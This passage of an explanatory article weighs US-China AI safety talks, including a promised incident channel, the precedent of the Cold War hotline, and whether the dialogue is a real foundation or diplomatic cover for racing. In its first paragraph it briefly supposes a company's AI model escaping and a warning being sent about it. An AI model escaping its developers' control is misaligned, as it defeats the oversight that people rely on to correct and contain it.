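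The incident channel falls between the first two rows. Both governments have promised it in writing, but nobody outside them can tell whether officials can use it yet. Bessent said on 10 November that they had agreed to establish it, which suggests it was not yet running. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. The military lines might carry an urgent AI warning in the meantime, although officers may not know much about a company's escaped model.

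### A slow foundation, or cover for racing?

People who see the talks as a foundation for later agreements can point out that arms control also started small. Washington and Moscow had a hotline nine years before they limited their missiles. The American and Chinese governments have moved from a single meeting of officials in Geneva to a written promise of an incident channel, made under an American president who dislikes AI rules. Xi and both American presidents have also endorsed some form of human control, which gives negotiators a phrase they can make more precise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold it back.

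The less charitable reading is that talks let both governments look responsible while they race. None of the official agreements is known to have delayed a model in either country. Trump announced guardrails and promised to resist regulation on the same day. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding, but also that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Wong and Fedasiuk think Beijing gains diplomatically even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive".

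The second reading describes the results so far quite well but is less convincing about motives. Both countries were building stronger models before they began to talk, and would almost certainly have continued without the talks. The talks would do real harm as cover if they relieved pressure for something better, for example if Congress dropped a testing law because a dialogue was under way. There is little sign of that. American legislators are still writing bills for frontier developers, and the White House opposes strict rules with or without a dialogue.

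It is also only about ten weeks since the Washington summit. That is too soon to expect a treaty, but long enough to appoint staff and agree on a first list of reportable incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union had their hotline working within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, and its operators sent each other test messages every hour. The United States and China could do the same without slowing any AI development. If the AI channel still has no staff, no definition of an incident and no test messages by the summer of 2027, the case for calling it a foundation will be much weaker.
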